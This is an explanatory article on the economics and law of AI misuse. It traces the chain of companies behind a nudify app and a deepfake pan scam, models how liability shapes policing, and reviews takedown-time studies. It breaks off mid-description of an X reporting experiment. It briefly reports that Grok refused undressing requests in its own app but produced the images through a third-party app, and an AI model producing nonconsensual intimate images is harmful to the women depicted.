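# Who bears the cost of AI misuse, and which intermediaries police it

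## Which companies stand between AI misuse and its victims, and who pays when it happens?

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a customer or third party to harm someone. Common forms include fraud with cloned voices or faces and intimate deepfakes, which are AI-generated sexual or nude images of real people made without their consent. The abuser needs a model to produce the voice or image, a computer to run it on, a way to reach customers or victims, and usually a way to collect money. Companies sell all of these, and each company could refuse. An intermediary is an app store, marketplace, advertising seller, payment company, cloud host or AI model provider that stands between an abuser and a victim or customer.

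Intermediaries matter largely because the abuser is often what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that nobody can find them or they have too little money to pay damages. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, count this among the main economic reasons for holding platforms liable instead. Some abusers make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of 181 websites that undress people in photographs, describes a high-traffic site with company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. One of its legal entities collects customers' money and another provides the service.

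For intimate deepfakes, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sorted the technologies involved into eleven categories with five roles:

- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites that put a simple interface on a model.
- **Distribution:** the platforms where the images circulate.
- **Discovery:** search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and forums where users help one another.
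- **Infrastructure:** sites that host code and models, and providers of cloud hosting, domain names and log-in services.
- **Monetisation:** payment processors.

For some categories of misuse, no company is in a position to refuse service. Anyone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion and run it at home, and after that its maker can't cut off access.

### One nudify subscription, from download to image

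A nudify app is an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into an intimate deepfake. In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* documented most of the chain of companies behind one such app. Researchers at the project, a research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, searched for "undress" in Apple's App Store and found an app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat. When they uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, they saw a notice that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might process the image. They then asked the app to show the woman topless, and it generated the image.

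The researchers used only free features. Suppose a customer then subscribes at $9.99 a week, the price the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* recorded in January 2026 for a similar app, WonderSnap. Under Apple's *Schedule 2* (2025), the contract for paid apps, Apple keeps 30%, or $3.00. Its share drops to 15% for developers who earn no more than $1 million a year, and for subscribers who stay longer than a year. Google takes less. Feng (2026), in *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*, announced that from 30 June Google would charge 10% on subscriptions plus 5% for using its billing, or $1.50 in total, in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area.

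Apple's and Google's app stores also sell advertisements in their search results, and the Tech Transparency Project found nudify apps among the advertisers. Apple does not always earn a commission on an app's sales. It receives nothing when an American customer pays on the developer's own website, according to *Update your app* (2026) by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Google announced in July 2026 that developers would owe it a fee on such sales from 1 October. Either store can refuse to list an app, run its advertisements or show it in search results.

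The customer's card payment also passes through a bank and a card company, but Apple collects the money itself. Apple is therefore the merchant on record, and the bank that handles its payments can see little about which app the money was for. That bank earns its fee on all of Apple's payments and could refuse only Apple as a whole, which is hardly a realistic threat.

xAI, at the far end of the chain, charges developers for access to its Grok model and runs Grok largely in its own data centres, so it is more or less both host and model provider. It could refuse the request or close the developer's account. Grok's own app refused such requests when the Tech Transparency Project tried them, but Grok produced the images when the request came through another firm's app. That app's developer, Masaki Matsushita, claimed not to have known that Grok could produce such images, tightened the app's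 moderation and kept using Grok.

Ding and colleagues point out that most nudify services do not name their model, so outsiders can rarely tell which one a service uses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that services on the open web typically build on free models. In those cases, the companies left that can refuse them service are hosts, delivery networks and payment firms. The institute saw no sign that the mainstream providers knew what they were serving.

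The woman in the photograph bears nearly all of the first loss. The customer got what he paid for, so he has no reason to want a refund. She bought nothing from Apple or xAI in this transaction, so she has no payment to dispute. This part of the damage is called externalised harm, meaning harm to people who can recover nothing from the intermediary and whose business the intermediary does not lose.

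If Apple or a payment provider refunds a customer, the contract requires the developer to reimburse the full price. On the $9.99 subscription, the developer received $6.99 but would owe $9.99, and Apple would keep its $3.00. The developer also takes on every claim that arises from the app. These promises protect Apple only as far as the developer can pay, although Apple may withhold money from developers it suspects of fraud and has up to 45 days after each month ends to pay developers. The victim is not bound by the contract and can still sue Apple, but the main obstacle is a statute discussed below.

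### One scam with a borrowed face

In a hypothetical but ordinary fraud, a swindler uses AI to generate a video in which a famous television cook recommends a $60 set of pans that doesn't exist. The swindler advertises the video on a social network and sends viewers to a web shop. A model provider sells the swindler a subscription, the social network sells the advertising, a host serves the shop, and a payment company accepts the shop as a merchant. All four companies earn money from the fraud, and any of them could have turned the swindler away.

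The payment company's position differs from the other companies' because of how card payments work. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules. An acquirer is the bank that takes card payments on a merchant's behalf and answers to the network for that merchant. Money flows from the buyer's bank through the network to the acquirer and then to the shop, which typically has it within a few days, according to the FDIC, a US bank regulator. A buyer whose goods never arrive notices some weeks later, usually after the shop has been paid.

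She can then ask her bank for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a customer's dispute. Under the procedure described by the OCC (1992), another US bank regulator, the acquirer investigates the complaint and, if it is valid, the buyer gets her money back at the merchant's expense. Buyers then had about four months to object, and a dispute could take six more to settle, so an acquirer could be liable for ten months of a merchant's sales. The deadlines have since changed, but the merchant still pays first, and if the shop has emptied its account and vanished, the acquirer bears the $60 loss.

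Acquirers cannot avoid responsibility by delegating. The OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook for bank examiners, makes the acquirer responsible for any payment firm it sponsors and for that firm's merchants. It also describes the business as high-volume and low-margin, so an acquirer earns a small fraction of each sale but risks losing the full price.

The buyer bears the loss for some weeks. It then passes to the merchant, but the merchant can't be made to pay, so the acquirer does. The social network keeps its advertising fee, and the cook whose face was used to sell the pans gets nothing.

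This result depends heavily on the payment having been made by card. If the swindler had cloned a grandson's voice and asked for bail money by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency, there would have been no chargeback, and the grandmother would generally have borne the loss unless a special rule shifted it to her bank.

### The ways an intermediary can lose money

Exposure is the money an intermediary expects to lose if a given misuse continues. It can arise through six channels, and their importance differs greatly between the two examples.

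| Channel | What the intermediary loses | Nudify subscription | Fake pan shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and chargebacks | The price of the sale, if the seller cannot repay it | Little: the customer is content and the developer owes any refund | The full price, for the acquirer |
| Network fines | A charge from the card network for breach of its rules | Remote, because the merchant on record is Apple | A real risk for the acquirer |
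| Damages | Compensation that a court awards to a victim | Unlikely for the store, less certain for the model provider | Unlikely for the social network |
| Regulatory penalties | A fine from a public authority | Depends on the country and on the intermediary's role | Depends on the country and on the intermediary's role |
| Stolen computing | The cost of work that nobody pays for | None while the developer pays its bills | Possible, if the swindler used a stolen card or account |
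| Lost customers | Future sales to users, advertisers or partners who leave | Possible after bad publicity | Possible, if users stop trusting the advertisements |

Chargebacks are applied automatically, one sale at a time, without a lawyer. A company pays damages only if a victim has the means to sue and a court is willing to hear the case. Lost customers may be the largest cost for a company like Apple, or close to nothing, and it is very hard to tell which from outside.

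### What American law adds and takes away

Damages are unlikely in the United States mainly because of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Its central sentence bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory restaurant review, the restaurant can sue the user but not the review site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Section 230* (2025), a defence of the law, describes the principle as responsibility for one's own words and actions. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a service faces little civil liability whether it leaves such material up or takes it down.

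Spier and Van Loo trace Section 230 to alarm in the 1990s over children coming across nude photographs online and anonymous defamation on bulletin boards. Judges and legislators feared that liability would stifle a young industry, and they assumed that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors anyway. Spier and Van Loo think this assumption is wrong, especially when the injured person is not a customer. It is unsettled how far Section 230 protects AI model providers, because it applies to information from another provider, and an image that a company's own model generated may not qualify.

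Section 230 does not extend to intellectual property, so for years a host could be liable for a user's pirated photograph but not for an intimate deepfake. Copyright has a notice-and-takedown system under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which the copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the infringing file. The host owes no damages for what its user did if it removes the file promptly, did not already know of the infringement and bans repeat offenders. A host that ignores the notice loses this protection, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

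The Take It Down Act has narrowed that gap. Since May 2026 it has required platforms, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission, to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a report. Ding and colleagues observe that it covers only the places where images circulate. It does not cover the app store, the payment company or the model provider in the first example. State laws mostly target individuals. Of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly target technology companies.

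### A hypothesis that could be wrong

An intermediary's written rules are a misleading guide to how well it polices misuse. Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", and Apple's rules exclude overtly sexual material. Yet researchers at Cornell and Georgetown got 109 of 155 face-swap apps in the two stores to produce intimate deepfakes, as reported in Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Writing a policy costs almost nothing, so a better measure is enforcement effort, meaning the money an intermediary spends and the sales it gives up to find and stop misuse. Outsiders seldom see the budget and have to infer this effort from signs such as how long removal takes, whether it comes before or after an outside complaint, and how many paying customers the company turns away.

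The hypothesis is that, for equally harmful misuses, enforcement effort rises with the intermediary's exposure and falls with its revenue from the misuse. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that app stores' income from nudify apps may explain their lack of vigilance, which would fit the revenue part of the hypothesis. But the fact that the stores earn money from these apps and police them loosely doesn't show that one causes the other. The misuses compared must also be equally harmful, because a company might simply work harder against worse ones.

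It would count against the hypothesis if an intermediary spent heavily, without being prompted, to fight a profitable misuse that cost it nothing. It would also count against it if exposure rose sharply, for instance because of a new penalty, but effort did not change afterwards, or if companies with similar exposure behaved very differently and the difference followed their managers' convictions or the difficulty of spotting the misuse.

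Counting lost customers as part of a company's exposure could make the hypothesis untestable. If every removal after a newspaper story counts as proof that the company feared for its reputation, no removal can contradict the hypothesis. Any estimate of exposure has to rest on what was in place before the company acted: contracts, statutes, fee schedules, and past fines.

Chargebacks raise a different problem, because a dispute gives the acquirer information as well as a loss. When the buyer of the pans complains, the acquirer learns that the shop is a fraud, but the woman in the photograph may never learn which app made the image, and if she does, she has no established way to tell the bank. Acquirers might therefore police fraud better because they hear about it sooner, whatever it costs them. We can separate the two explanations by looking at intermediaries that know of a misuse and lose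 nothing by it. Some of the app stores and payment companies that serve nudify apps are examples. The stores' own search boxes led researchers to the apps, and Ding and colleagues report that in 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to tell them that sellers of these tools were using their services.

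## What does economic theory predict about how hard an intermediary will police?

The idea that enforcement effort follows exposure comes from the economics of accident law. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Cost of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom economists now call the cheapest cost avoider. For most AI misuse, that person is the abuser. As Spier and Van Loo point out, someone thinking of uploading a deepfake sex video can refrain at no cost, whereas a platform has to pay for software and staff to find it. If courts could reliably make abusers pay, there would be little reason to hold platforms liable.

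*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. A man with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as a liability of $30,000, because that is all he can lose. Suppose he could cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 20% to 10% by taking a precaution that requires effort he values at $5,000. He ought to take it, because it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, he pays for harm however careful he was, so the precaution saves him only $3,000 and he doesn't take it. Under negligence, he pays only if he took too little care, so the precaution saves him his whole expected payment of $6,000 and he takes it. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that the ranking of the two rules can reverse when care costs money. Neither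 rule deters a swindler with a false name and an empty account, because he has nothing to lose.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to stop it. A gatekeeper, in this sense, is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Punishing the wrongdoer is the normal strategy, so the case for gatekeeper liability starts where that strategy fails. The gatekeeper must also have too little reason of its own to refuse, and it must be able to tell wrongdoers from other customers at a reasonable cost. Finally, its refusal must stop the wrongdoer, not just send them to another provider. For example, liability for a single host achieves little if a nudify site can move to another host the same afternoon.

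### Hua and Spier's platform

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) presents a formal model of a platform that stands between users and firms, such as advertisers or sellers. Users join for free, and firms pay for each interaction with a user. Each firm is either harmful or safe, and only the firm knows which.

The platform first announces its price and how hard it will audit, and firms then decide whether to join. The platform audits those that join and blocks the harmful ones it detects. The remaining firms deal with users, and injured users sue. Auditing gets steeply more expensive as the share of harmful firms caught approaches 100%, so a few harmful firms always get through.

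Hua and Spier's model is algebraic, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose one firm in ten is harmful. A harmful firm gains $30 from each interaction and has a 50% chance of doing the user $100 of damage, so its expected harm is $50. A safe firm gains $20 and has a 10% chance of doing the same damage, so its expected harm is $10. On average, each interaction with a safe firm therefore creates $10 of value, and each interaction with a harmful firm destroys $20.

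If firms can pay damages in full, the platform's liability is unnecessary. A harmful firm would gain $30 but expects to pay $50 in damages, so it stays away even if access is free, and the platform has nobody to block. A safe firm expects to pay $10 in damages and still profits.

Now suppose that firms are judgment-proof and pay nothing for the harm they cause. A harmful firm would pay up to $30 for access and a safe firm up to $20. The platform charges $20, because a higher price would drive out the safe firms, which are nine-tenths of its business, before the harmful ones. Each harmful firm therefore brings in $20 per interaction and costs the platform nothing, so without liability the platform does no auditing.

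Next, suppose a court makes the platform pay damages to each injured user. Half of a harmful firm's interactions end in injury, so damages of $40 cost the platform $20 per interaction, which cancels its fee. Below $40, the platform still does nothing. Above $40, it starts to audit, and it audits harder as damages rise. Full damages of $100 cost it $50 per interaction, so it gains $30 by blocking a harmful firm. Hua and Spier put the gain to society at only $20. The platform therefore audits too much, and the right level of damages in this example is $80.

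The $10 gap is the harmful firm's own profit after paying the fee, which Hua and Spier count as part of social welfare. That is reasonable for a seller of cheap, fairly dangerous hoverboards, but less so for the fake pan shop, whose profit is its victims' money. If the harmful firm's $30 gain doesn't count, blocking the firm is worth $50 to society. A fully liable platform gains only $30 from blocking it, so it polices too little. Whether full liability leads to too much policing or too little therefore depends largely on whose gains we count.

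A platform can also use its price to keep harmful firms out, but only when they value access less than safe firms do. Suppose firms can pay $27 to each injured user. Access is then worth $16.50 to a harmful firm and $17.30 to a safe one. A price of $17.30 would keep every harmful firm out, but the platform earns more by charging $16.50 and admitting everyone. If the platform also owed $20 per injury, it would earn more by charging $17.30. Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability can be worth having even when audits can't detect harmful firms, because the platform can still raise its price. Their main analysis excludes a price charged only to harmful firms the platform has already detected, since that would give the platform more reason to keep them.

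### Victims who can leave and victims who cannot

In that version of the model, users can't refuse an interaction, and the results are the same if the victims don't use the platform. Hua and Spier then consider a marketplace where users choose whether to buy. Wary buyers pay less for a product that might hurt them, so sellers can't pay the platform as much for access. The platform therefore loses revenue and bears part of the harm even without a lawsuit.

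How much the platform should pay in damages depends on how much of the harm buyers take into account. With the numbers above and judgment-proof sellers, the right level of damages is $80 if buyers ignore the harm and $60 if they consider half of it. Once they consider 80% or more, the platform should owe nothing, because the fall in its revenue already makes it audit enough or even too much. At the other extreme, the harm to the woman in a nudified photograph doesn't lower what the buyer will pay.

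These results assume that buyers can see how hard the platform audits. If they can't, they judge the platform by the average effort they expect, so secretly cutting its effort loses it no sales right away. Liability then becomes useful even when buyers take all possible harm into account. In the same example, the right damages rise from zero to between $72 and $75. Few shoppers know how carefully a social network checks its advertisers, so this case seems more realistic for the pan shop.

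Spier and Van Loo add several reasons why real users don't discipline platforms the way well-informed buyers would. The reviews that users rely on are easy to manipulate. Users also give too little weight to later harm, and one study that Spier and Van Loo cite attributes about 30% of social media use to self-control problems. A platform gains most by pleasing users who are about to leave, and these users may care less about safety than those who would stay anyway. Misuse can also make money for a platform even when the abuser buys nothing, because a viral deepfake keeps other users looking at advertisements.

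The main economic argument on the other side comes from Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who in 2010 questioned the value of product liability. They argued that buyers already pay more for safer goods and regulators police the rest, so lawsuits add little except legal costs. Their evidence included George Priest's finding of no connection, across many industries, between the growth of product-liability litigation and accident rates, and smaller studies of light aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines that also found none. Spier and Van Loo reply that this evidence is thin, partly because safety regulation was changing at the same time, and that the argument fits mature products sold to informed buyers under a strong regulator. Polinsky and Shavell treated injured strangers separately from injured customers, so their doubts have some force for the buyer of the pans but don't apply to the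 cook whose face was used to sell them.

Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, explain why a platform may protect some outsiders and not others. A very large marketplace that ignores counterfeits hurts brand owners who also sell there, so it loses some business itself. A small network for extremists loses nothing when its users abuse people who would never join. Lefouili and Madio also doubt that users can put much pressure on a dominant platform by threatening to leave. A user who leaves a social network alone loses her contacts, and it is difficult to persuade them all to move together. A platform might therefore police carefully while it is growing and relax once its users find it hard to leave.

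### What liability changes besides policing

An intermediary that faces a new liability can respond in ways other than catching more offenders. Lefouili and Madio expect a marketplace to pass part of the cost on to sellers, which would drive away some sellers and then some buyers. The marketplace may also stop hosting other people's goods and sell its own, which it can inspect. A social network may show more advertisements, collect more personal data or demand identity documents. Smaller firms may not survive a very strict rule.

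An intermediary may also try to shift the liability by contract, as Apple does with its developers. Such terms bind only the people who accept them, so harm to outsiders could cost an intermediary the most if the law let them sue.

A badly drafted rule can even reduce policing. Under the European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host was not liable for illegal material it did not know about, and the directive had no clause protecting hosts that searched for such material in good faith. Lefouili and Madio report other economists' concern that this gave platforms a reason not to look. Such a host would remove material quickly after a complaint but do little searching of its own.

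*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) shows that stricter policing of counterfeits can hurt the designers it is meant to protect. In the paper's model, designers sell original products through a marketplace and imitators sell cheap copies, some of which infringe the designers' rights. Buyers know which is which. More screening removes some copies, so each designer faces less competition and earns more per product. But buyers who liked the cheap copies may leave the marketplace, which leaves designers with fewer customers. If enough buyers leave, designers create fewer new products, and the platform, designers, imitators and buyers all end up worse off. The platform's commission may rise or fall with more screening.

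That welfare result depends on counting buyers' enjoyment of a copy as a benefit, and few people would do the same for customers of a nudify app. The point about incentives still applies, since a store has less reason to remove a product that its own customers want. Jeon and colleagues also consider brands strong enough to sell only through their own shops, such as the shoemaker Louboutin. The marketplace earns nothing from such a brand, and the stronger the brand's reputation, the weaker the marketplace's incentive to remove copies. By the same reasoning, a company that spends heavily on advertising should find it easier to get a fake advertisement removed than a television cook who spends nothing would.

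### A worked illustration

A much smaller model than Hua and Spier's is enough to show how revenue, exposure and the cost of policing combine. Take one attempted misuse, such as one sale by an abusive app, and write:

- *r* for the revenue the intermediary keeps if the misuse goes ahead
- *L* for the loss it then expects to bear, which is its exposure
- *e* for the share of such misuse that it blocks, between 0 and 1
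- *f* for what it loses through wrongly blocked customers, in proportion to *e*
- (*k*/2)*e*² for the cost of detection, which rises faster as *e* approaches 1

The intermediary chooses *e* to make its profit as large as possible:

(1 − *e*)(*r* − *L*) − *fe* − (*k*/2)*e*²

Blocking slightly more misuse saves *L*, gives up *r*, loses *f* and adds *ke* to the cost of detection. The intermediary stops where these balance, so

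*e* = (*L* − *r* − *f*)/*k*

with *e* held at 0 if the formula gives a negative number and at 1 if it gives more than 1.

In this example, *r* is $3, about what Apple keeps from a $9.99 weekly subscription. The other values are invented. *f* is $2, *k* is $20, and *h*, the harm from each misuse, is $20. Detection then costs $2.50 to block half of all misuse and $10 to block all of it.

Society's cost is the sum of the harm that gets through, the cost of wrongly blocked customers, and the cost of detection: (1 − *e*)*h* + *fe* + (*k*/2)*e*². It is lowest when *e* = (*h* − *f*)/*k*, which here is 0.9. This sum excludes the abuser's gain and the intermediary's fee, which only transfers money from the abuser to the intermediary.

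| Exposure per misuse (*L*) | Share blocked (*e*) | Harm that gets through | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | $20 | $20.00 |
| $10 | 0.25 | $15 | $16.13 |
| $20 (full liability) | 0.75 | $5 | $12.13 |
| $23 | 0.90 | $2 | $11.90 |

An intermediary's exposure is its expected loss, so if victims have a right to $20 in damages but only one in twenty collects, the exposure is $1. The intermediary blocks nothing until exposure passes $5, the sum of the fee and the cost of false alarms, so a $1 exposure has no effect. Above $5, each extra dollar raises the share blocked by five percentage points.

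Under full liability, the intermediary stops at 0.75 because it still keeps its $3 fee on whatever it lets through. It would reach 0.9 only if it had to pay for the harm and give up the fee as well, $23 in all. Full liability still achieves 97% of the possible saving in social cost, so the difference between $20 and $23 matters far less than the difference between $1 and $20.

The ranking can also reverse. The model includes only the intermediary's own loss from wrongly blocked customers, but a developer whose honest photo app is removed from a store also loses. If such people lose another $4 that the intermediary doesn't bear, the best share to block falls to 0.7, and full liability leads the intermediary to block slightly too much.

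Spier and Van Loo give an example of the same danger when ordinary users enjoy the material. A post harms outsiders by $40, gives users $15 of benefit and earns the platform $30. The benefits exceed the harm, so on these figures the post should stay, but a platform that had to pay $40 in damages would remove it. They would set damages at the harm minus the users' benefit, or $25. Such removals are a serious concern for political speech. For intimate deepfakes, the concern depends on subtracting the viewers' enjoyment from the woman's injury, which hardly anybody would do.

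### Strict liability or negligence

So far the intermediary has paid for every misuse that gets through, as it would under strict liability. Suppose instead that a court finds it negligent only if it blocks less than 0.9 of misuse. An intermediary that meets this standard spends $8.10 on detection, loses $1.80 through false alarms and keeps $0.30 in fees, for a net cost of $9.60. If it ignores the standard and owes $20 for each misuse that gets through, its cheapest option is to block 0.75, at a net cost of $11.38. It therefore complies, and society gets the 0.9 that it did not get under full strict liability.

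Negligence works here because, as Shavell explained, meeting the standard removes all of the intermediary's liability rather than a small part of it. The same feature makes the rule fragile. If only half the victims recover their $20, ignoring the standard costs the intermediary $6.38, which is less than compliance, so it goes back to blocking a quarter of misuse. It complies only once expected damages pass about $15, at which point the share of misuse it blocks jumps from roughly half to 90%.

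Negligence also requires a court to decide what conduct was reasonable and whether the company met that standard. Spier and Van Loo regard this as the chief weakness of negligence for platforms, because the technology changes quickly. Strict liability avoids that inquiry but invites more lawsuits, because victims can win without showing fault. Spier and Van Loo think a fault-based rule could be adequate in typical cases, and that strict liability could make sense for extreme ones, such as child sexual abuse material, if reasonable precautions would not prevent the harm.

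The two rules also affect how large a platform grows. Under strict liability, a platform pays even for harm that reasonable care could not have prevented, and it has to recover that money. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) found that both rules lead to efficient precautions but to different numbers of consumers. The platform in that model earns its money from consumers and advertisers in general, not from the misuse itself, so the problem of the retained fee does not arise. An app store's commission on a nudify subscription is income from the misuse, so the choice of rule could also affect that kind of intermediary's precautions.

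### Predictions that evidence can test

The formula and the models above imply differences between cases that outsiders can sometimes observe.

| Comparison | Predicted enforcement effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A token penalty against none | The same | Exposure still falls short of revenue plus the cost of false alarms |
| Large exposure against small | Higher, especially where detection is cheap | Each extra dollar of *L* adds 1/*k* to *e* |
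| A commission on the misuse against none | Lower | A dollar of revenue cancels a dollar of exposure |
| Misuse that resembles honest business against misuse that stands out | Lower | Both *f* and *k* are larger |
| Victims who are valued customers against strangers | Higher | The customers can take their business away |
| Worse harm to strangers, with exposure unchanged | The same | *h* does not enter the intermediary's sum |
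| Liability only after a complaint against liability for all harm | Fast removal once someone complains, little searching before | Material that nobody has reported costs nothing |
| A legal standard backed by large damages against liability for all harm | Clustered at the standard | Further effort earns no reward |

The model's boldest prediction is that if the harm to each stranger rose from $20 to $200 and she still couldn't recover anything, the intermediary would not block a single extra sale. But some of the people who run real companies would care about that harm. Suppose a manager cares about strangers' losses half as much as about the company's own. With *h* at $20, that has the same effect as another $10 of exposure, and an intermediary that would have done nothing at *L* = $1 blocks 30% of the misuse. From the outside, this company looks the same as one that fears an $11 loss.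 To tell them apart, we need cases in which the harm is similar but exposure differs, or in which exposure changed on a known date while the managers stayed the same.

Chargebacks create a similar difficulty, because each dispute raises *L* and also brings information that lowers *k*. A report from a victim or a journalist may lower *k* without adding any legal liability. If exposure is still below the $5 threshold, the model predicts that the intermediary will not remove the app, even after reading the report.

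## Is harmful material removed faster when someone stands to lose money?

Removal times are the easiest sign of enforcement effort to measure from outside. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared them for several kinds of criminal website. The data predate generative AI but involve much the same parties as the fake pan shop: a swindler, a host that could refuse service, and often a company whose name the swindler uses.

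Moore and Clayton's most detailed figures concern phishing sites, which imitate a real company's website to collect its customers' passwords. In January 2008, they followed the sites that imitated two well-known brands of one e-commerce company. They gathered addresses from several sources and monitored each site until the fake page disappeared. The company kept a list of the fakes it knew about, so they could also see which ones it had missed.

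The data on child sexual abuse images came from daily checks by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that takes reports from the public. The study also covered fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, and money-mule recruiters, which advertise jobs passing on stolen money.

| Type of site | Who asked for removal | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
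|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the company | The impersonated company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on free hosting, missed by the company | Not the company | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Phishing on hijacked computers, known to the company | The impersonated company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on hijacked computers, missed by the company | Not the company | 88 | 103.8 | 10 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
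| Money-mule recruiters | Mostly volunteers | 67 | 308 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 |

A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers' system could visit them.

### The person who asks

Phishing sites that the impersonated company knew about lasted about four hours on average, while those it had missed lasted more than 100 hours. Both groups used the same kinds of hosting, and hosts generally acted promptly once the company asked. Moore and Clayton therefore attribute the difference to the incentives of whoever requests removal, rather than those of the host. The company has good reason to find fake sites and press hosts to remove them, because each one could cause fraud losses and make customers stop trusting it. Sites the company missed may also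 have been too obscure for anyone else to report, which could explain part of the gap.

One gang's mule-recruitment sites provide a cleaner comparison. In October 2007, the gang impersonated a real firm, the Draper Investment Company, under seven domain names. All seven sites disappeared at the same moment, after at most 62 hours online. About a week later, the same design reappeared under the name of an invented firm, Cronos Investment, on sites that lasted 214 hours on average. Draper apparently had the first set removed, but there was no real firm to complain about the second. This is only one case, and most impersonated firms just posted a warning on their own websites.

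Technical difficulty explains some of the differences, but not the largest. The pharmacies used a technique called fast-flux, in which a domain name points to a constantly changing set of hijacked computers, so the only practical remedy is to suspend the name. Phishing sites that used the same technique lasted 96 hours on average, and the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long. The medians give less support to the idea that a financial stake speeds removal. Half of the fake escrow sites were gone within 24.5 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for fast-flux phishing sites, even though the volunteers pursuing the escrow sites had no money at stake and the banks pursuing the phishing sites did. The volunteers probably did worse than this suggests, because they knew of only about a quarter of the escrow sites found through targeted web searches.

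Banks mostly ignored the sites that recruited money mules, even though phishing gangs need mules to get the stolen money out. A bank that removed a recruiter's site would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, 2016) reports much the same from interviews with 24 people involved in removing criminal websites. Companies typically pursued only the sites that impersonated them. Some ignored even those if the likely damage was small, and spent the money on detecting stolen passwords instead. The six police interviewees reported about 3,000 of the 1.3 million removals reported by all participants, though organisations count removals differently.

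Child sexual abuse images took 30 days on average to be removed, even though they carry some of the gravest criminal penalties of any material online. The Internet Watch Foundation contacted hosts directly only in Britain, where it expected removal within 48 hours. For sites abroad, it told the police and sometimes a local hotline, and took no further action. According to Clayton's Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*, the United States hosted around half of these sites. But the American hotline sent notices only to its own members, and severe penalties could do little to hurry hosts that had not received a notice.

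Removal was often temporary as well. Within 24 weeks, abuse images had returned to 41% of the sites, and criminals had broken back into about 22% of the hijacked computers used for phishing.

### What this means for the host's own exposure

Hosts of phishing sites removed the pages within hours, even though they stood to lose very little if they didn't. No law set out what a phishing notice had to contain or what would happen to a host that ignored one, and courts almost never got involved. At first sight, this counts against the hypothesis that intermediaries remove harmful material faster when they themselves stand to lose money.

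The formula from the previous section, *e* = (*L* − *r* − *f*)/*k*, may reconcile these findings. A free host earns almost nothing from a phishing page, so *r* is close to zero. The page is plainly criminal, so the host loses no honest customers by deleting it, and *f* is also close to zero. Suppose the host's exposure *L* is only $1. If detection is expensive, with *k* at $20, the host blocks 5% of such pages. If precise notices from banks lower *k* to $1, it blocks them all. An app store that keeps $3 of each nudify subscription and has the same $1 of exposure would remove nothing at any value of *k*. Results from phishing are therefore weak evidence about misuse that earns the intermediary money.

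Moore and Clayton also offer a simpler explanation, that most system administrators remove phishing because they recognise it as a crime. Ordinary decency may be enough to make them act when the notice is clear and the customer is stealing from people.

A proper test would compare hosts that receive the same complaint but face different liability. Moore and Clayton mention one such case but don't measure how long removal took. British law made hosts liable for a defamatory post once they were notified of it, while Section 230 protected American hosts even after a complaint. Defamatory material disappeared fairly promptly from British sites, but stayed up for a considerable time when someone republished it on an American site. This seems to count against their conclusion that the legal framework matters little.

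The risk of losing money can also make hosts remove material they should keep. Moore and Clayton describe an experiment in which Oxford researchers posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and then falsely complained that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury and left the extract up when the researchers would not make one. In a similar Dutch experiment, seven of ten hosts removed a text from 1871 that was long out of copyright.

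### The same pictures under two kinds of report

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much closer test on X, formerly Twitter. A conference accepted the paper for publication in October 2026. The researchers used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with face-recognition and image-search services that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

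The researchers reported the posts from five accounts through X's copyright form and those from the other five through its form for non-consensual nudity. The complainant said in the copyright reports that she owned the copyright to the photo, and in the nudity reports that the photo showed her. In both types of report, she said that she did not consent to the photo being posted and asked X to remove it immediately.

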